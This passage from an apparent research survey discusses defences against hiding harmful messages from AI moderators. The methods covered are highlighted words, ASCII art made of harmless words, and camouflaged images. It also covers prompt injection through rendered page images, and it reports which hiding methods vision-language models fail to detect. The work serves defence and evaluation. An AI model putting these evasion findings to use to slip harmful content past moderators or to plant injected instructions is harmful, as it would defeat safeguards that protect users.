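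Yang and colleagues similarly argue, in general terms, that a defence has to build in the rules by which the text was altered, and that prompts with instructions or examples depend too much on their wording and do not generalise. They say developers can retrain BERT-style classifiers on altered texts, but their discussion of this defence gives no figures for how many attacks the retrained classifiers catch or how many harmless posts they flag.

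They also argued that no company could fix the problem alone, and gave this as a reason for not warning the six companies before submitting the paper. They promised to notify each company's security team after acceptance. None of the six appears to have replied publicly.

### Defences that look at the page

An operator could instead give a vision-language model an image of the page. This would preserve the highlighting and the position of every word, unlike VertAttack's image-reading test, which converted the image back into text.

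Developers already use images to protect models from prompt injection. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes a defence that turns untrusted text, such as an email, into a picture before the model reads it. The model can still use the content but is less likely to follow instructions hidden in it. The standard version prints black text on a white background, but a moderator would need an image of the page as users see it, including colours and highlighting.

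Image quality affects how models respond to text in images. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) tested injected instructions in documents rendered at different sizes. With one model, larger type and a wider image each raised the rate at which it followed the instructions by more than 25 percentage points. At the coarsest setting, the model's F1 score on ordinary questions about the documents also fell, from 48.7 to 42.2. A blurred image therefore offers some protection against prompt injection, but it probably makes moderation less effective, because a model cannot flag words it cannot read.

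A sharper image does not always improve detection. *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art* (Hua and West, 2026) tested eight vision-language models at ten resolutions on harmful words drawn as large letters made of smaller characters. A word counted as detected if the model described the image as negative. Averaged over models and resolutions, the detection rate was 45% for letters made of solid blocks and 6% for letters made of positive English words. At full resolution, the two strongest models detected none of the harmful words made of positive ones.

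Shrinking the image often improved detection because the small characters blurred and the large shape became easier to see. In 37 of the 62 combinations of model and character type that Hua and West could test, detection fell significantly as resolution rose. A moderator looking for both kinds of hidden message might have to check each post twice, at high resolution for scattered words and at low resolution for large shapes.

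Scattered words should be easier for a vision model to read than drawn ones, because their letters are ordinary print. In Li and colleagues' experiment with camouflaged images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B read every word printed in black on white, 74% of those formed from objects such as shells, and 0.6% of those formed by the arrangement of a whole scene. Fine-tuning on camouflaged images raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy by about 56 percentage points, but like other adversarial training, it requires examples of the attack.

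A model that can read every word may still fail to detect a sentence formed by the highlighted ones. It may also flag highlighted text even when it is harmless. A useful test would give the model the same reviews in three versions: one with a harmful message highlighted, one with a harmless message highlighted, and one with ordinary words highlighted for emphasis. The last two versions would show how many harmless posts the operator would remove to catch the harmful ones.
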